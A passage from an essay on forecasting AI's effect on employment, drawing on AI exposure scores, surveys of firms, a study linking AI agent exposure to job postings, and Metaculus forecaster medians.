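The 240 projects don't match the economy's occupation mix (how many people do each kind of work), because they come from one freelance marketplace and lean towards design, while an economy also contains nurses, drivers and cooks. The usual way to extend a result to the whole economy is to score every occupation for its exposure to AI. Lund and colleagues trace the most cited scores to a 2023 study, which estimated that 80% of American workers could use a language model to speed up at least a tenth of their tasks, and that 19% could do so for at least half. The study measured assistance from a model of that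 time, so its figures don't show how many workers AI could replace now.

Updating the scores doesn't fix them. Lund and colleagues cite an experiment in which Yin and others gave three newer AI models the same scoring instructions and got average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6. An error of that size in one step is larger than the difference between any two curves in the backtest.

Some economists think the occupation mix matters less than it seems. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* uses evidence from the pandemic to argue that physical work wouldn't hold back an economy that had fully automated its remote work. In its most conservative scenario, the economy doubles in size. The argument assumes complete automation of remote work, so it offers little evidence about an economy in which AI passes 41% of selected projects.

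AI adoption has been slow to reduce employment. Orrell (2026), in *The Daily Scrape*, summarises a survey of executives in several countries who reported that AI had almost no net effect on employment over the previous three years, though 78% of their firms use it. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*, report that 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the next year's survey, 14% said it had.

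The averages may hide an effect on hiring. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) combines 34.8 million American job postings with an estimate of each public firm's exposure to AI agents, based on how closely its share price moved with agents' weekly token use. Firms one standard deviation more exposed had 2.1% lower growth in postings over the next six months, and 4.7% lower after the release of Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable coding agent. The decline was concentrated in non-senior jobs. Exposure to AI use in general made no clear difference after accounting for exposure to agents, which fits the distinction between assisting a worker and replacing one. The measure depends on investors correctly guessing which firms agents will affect, although firms' own statements about using AI broadly agree with it.

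Other researchers disagree about the cause. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites researchers who found the same decline among young workers in Denmark, but no link to whether a worker's own firm encouraged AI use. Others it cites attribute the falling share of junior hires in exposed jobs to remote work.

New demand is the hardest step to forecast because it includes work that doesn't exist yet and so can't be listed in a table like the one above. According to an overview from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, 60% of American jobs in 2018 were in professions that hadn't existed in 1940.

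Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* asks a community of forecasters to predict employment directly. Their median forecast is that American employment will be 1% higher in 2027, 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035. One forecaster points out that the number of photographic process workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, although digital cameras had made most of their work obsolete. Another expects employment to hold up until 2030, because some jobs will still need a person for one step and cheaper services will attract extra demand, but expects mass unemployment by 2035.

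A forecast fall of 0.5% by 2030 could be right even if AI passes more than 90% of the survey's text tasks by then, because the steps between passing tasks and replacing workers could prevent nearly all of the replacement. They could also prevent much less of it than the forecasters think. Being good at predicting scores doesn't help much in judging how much, since forecasters who agree on next year's pass rate can disagree by decades about when its effects will follow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected AI to surpass humans at every cognitive task by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as well as people who expected it later.
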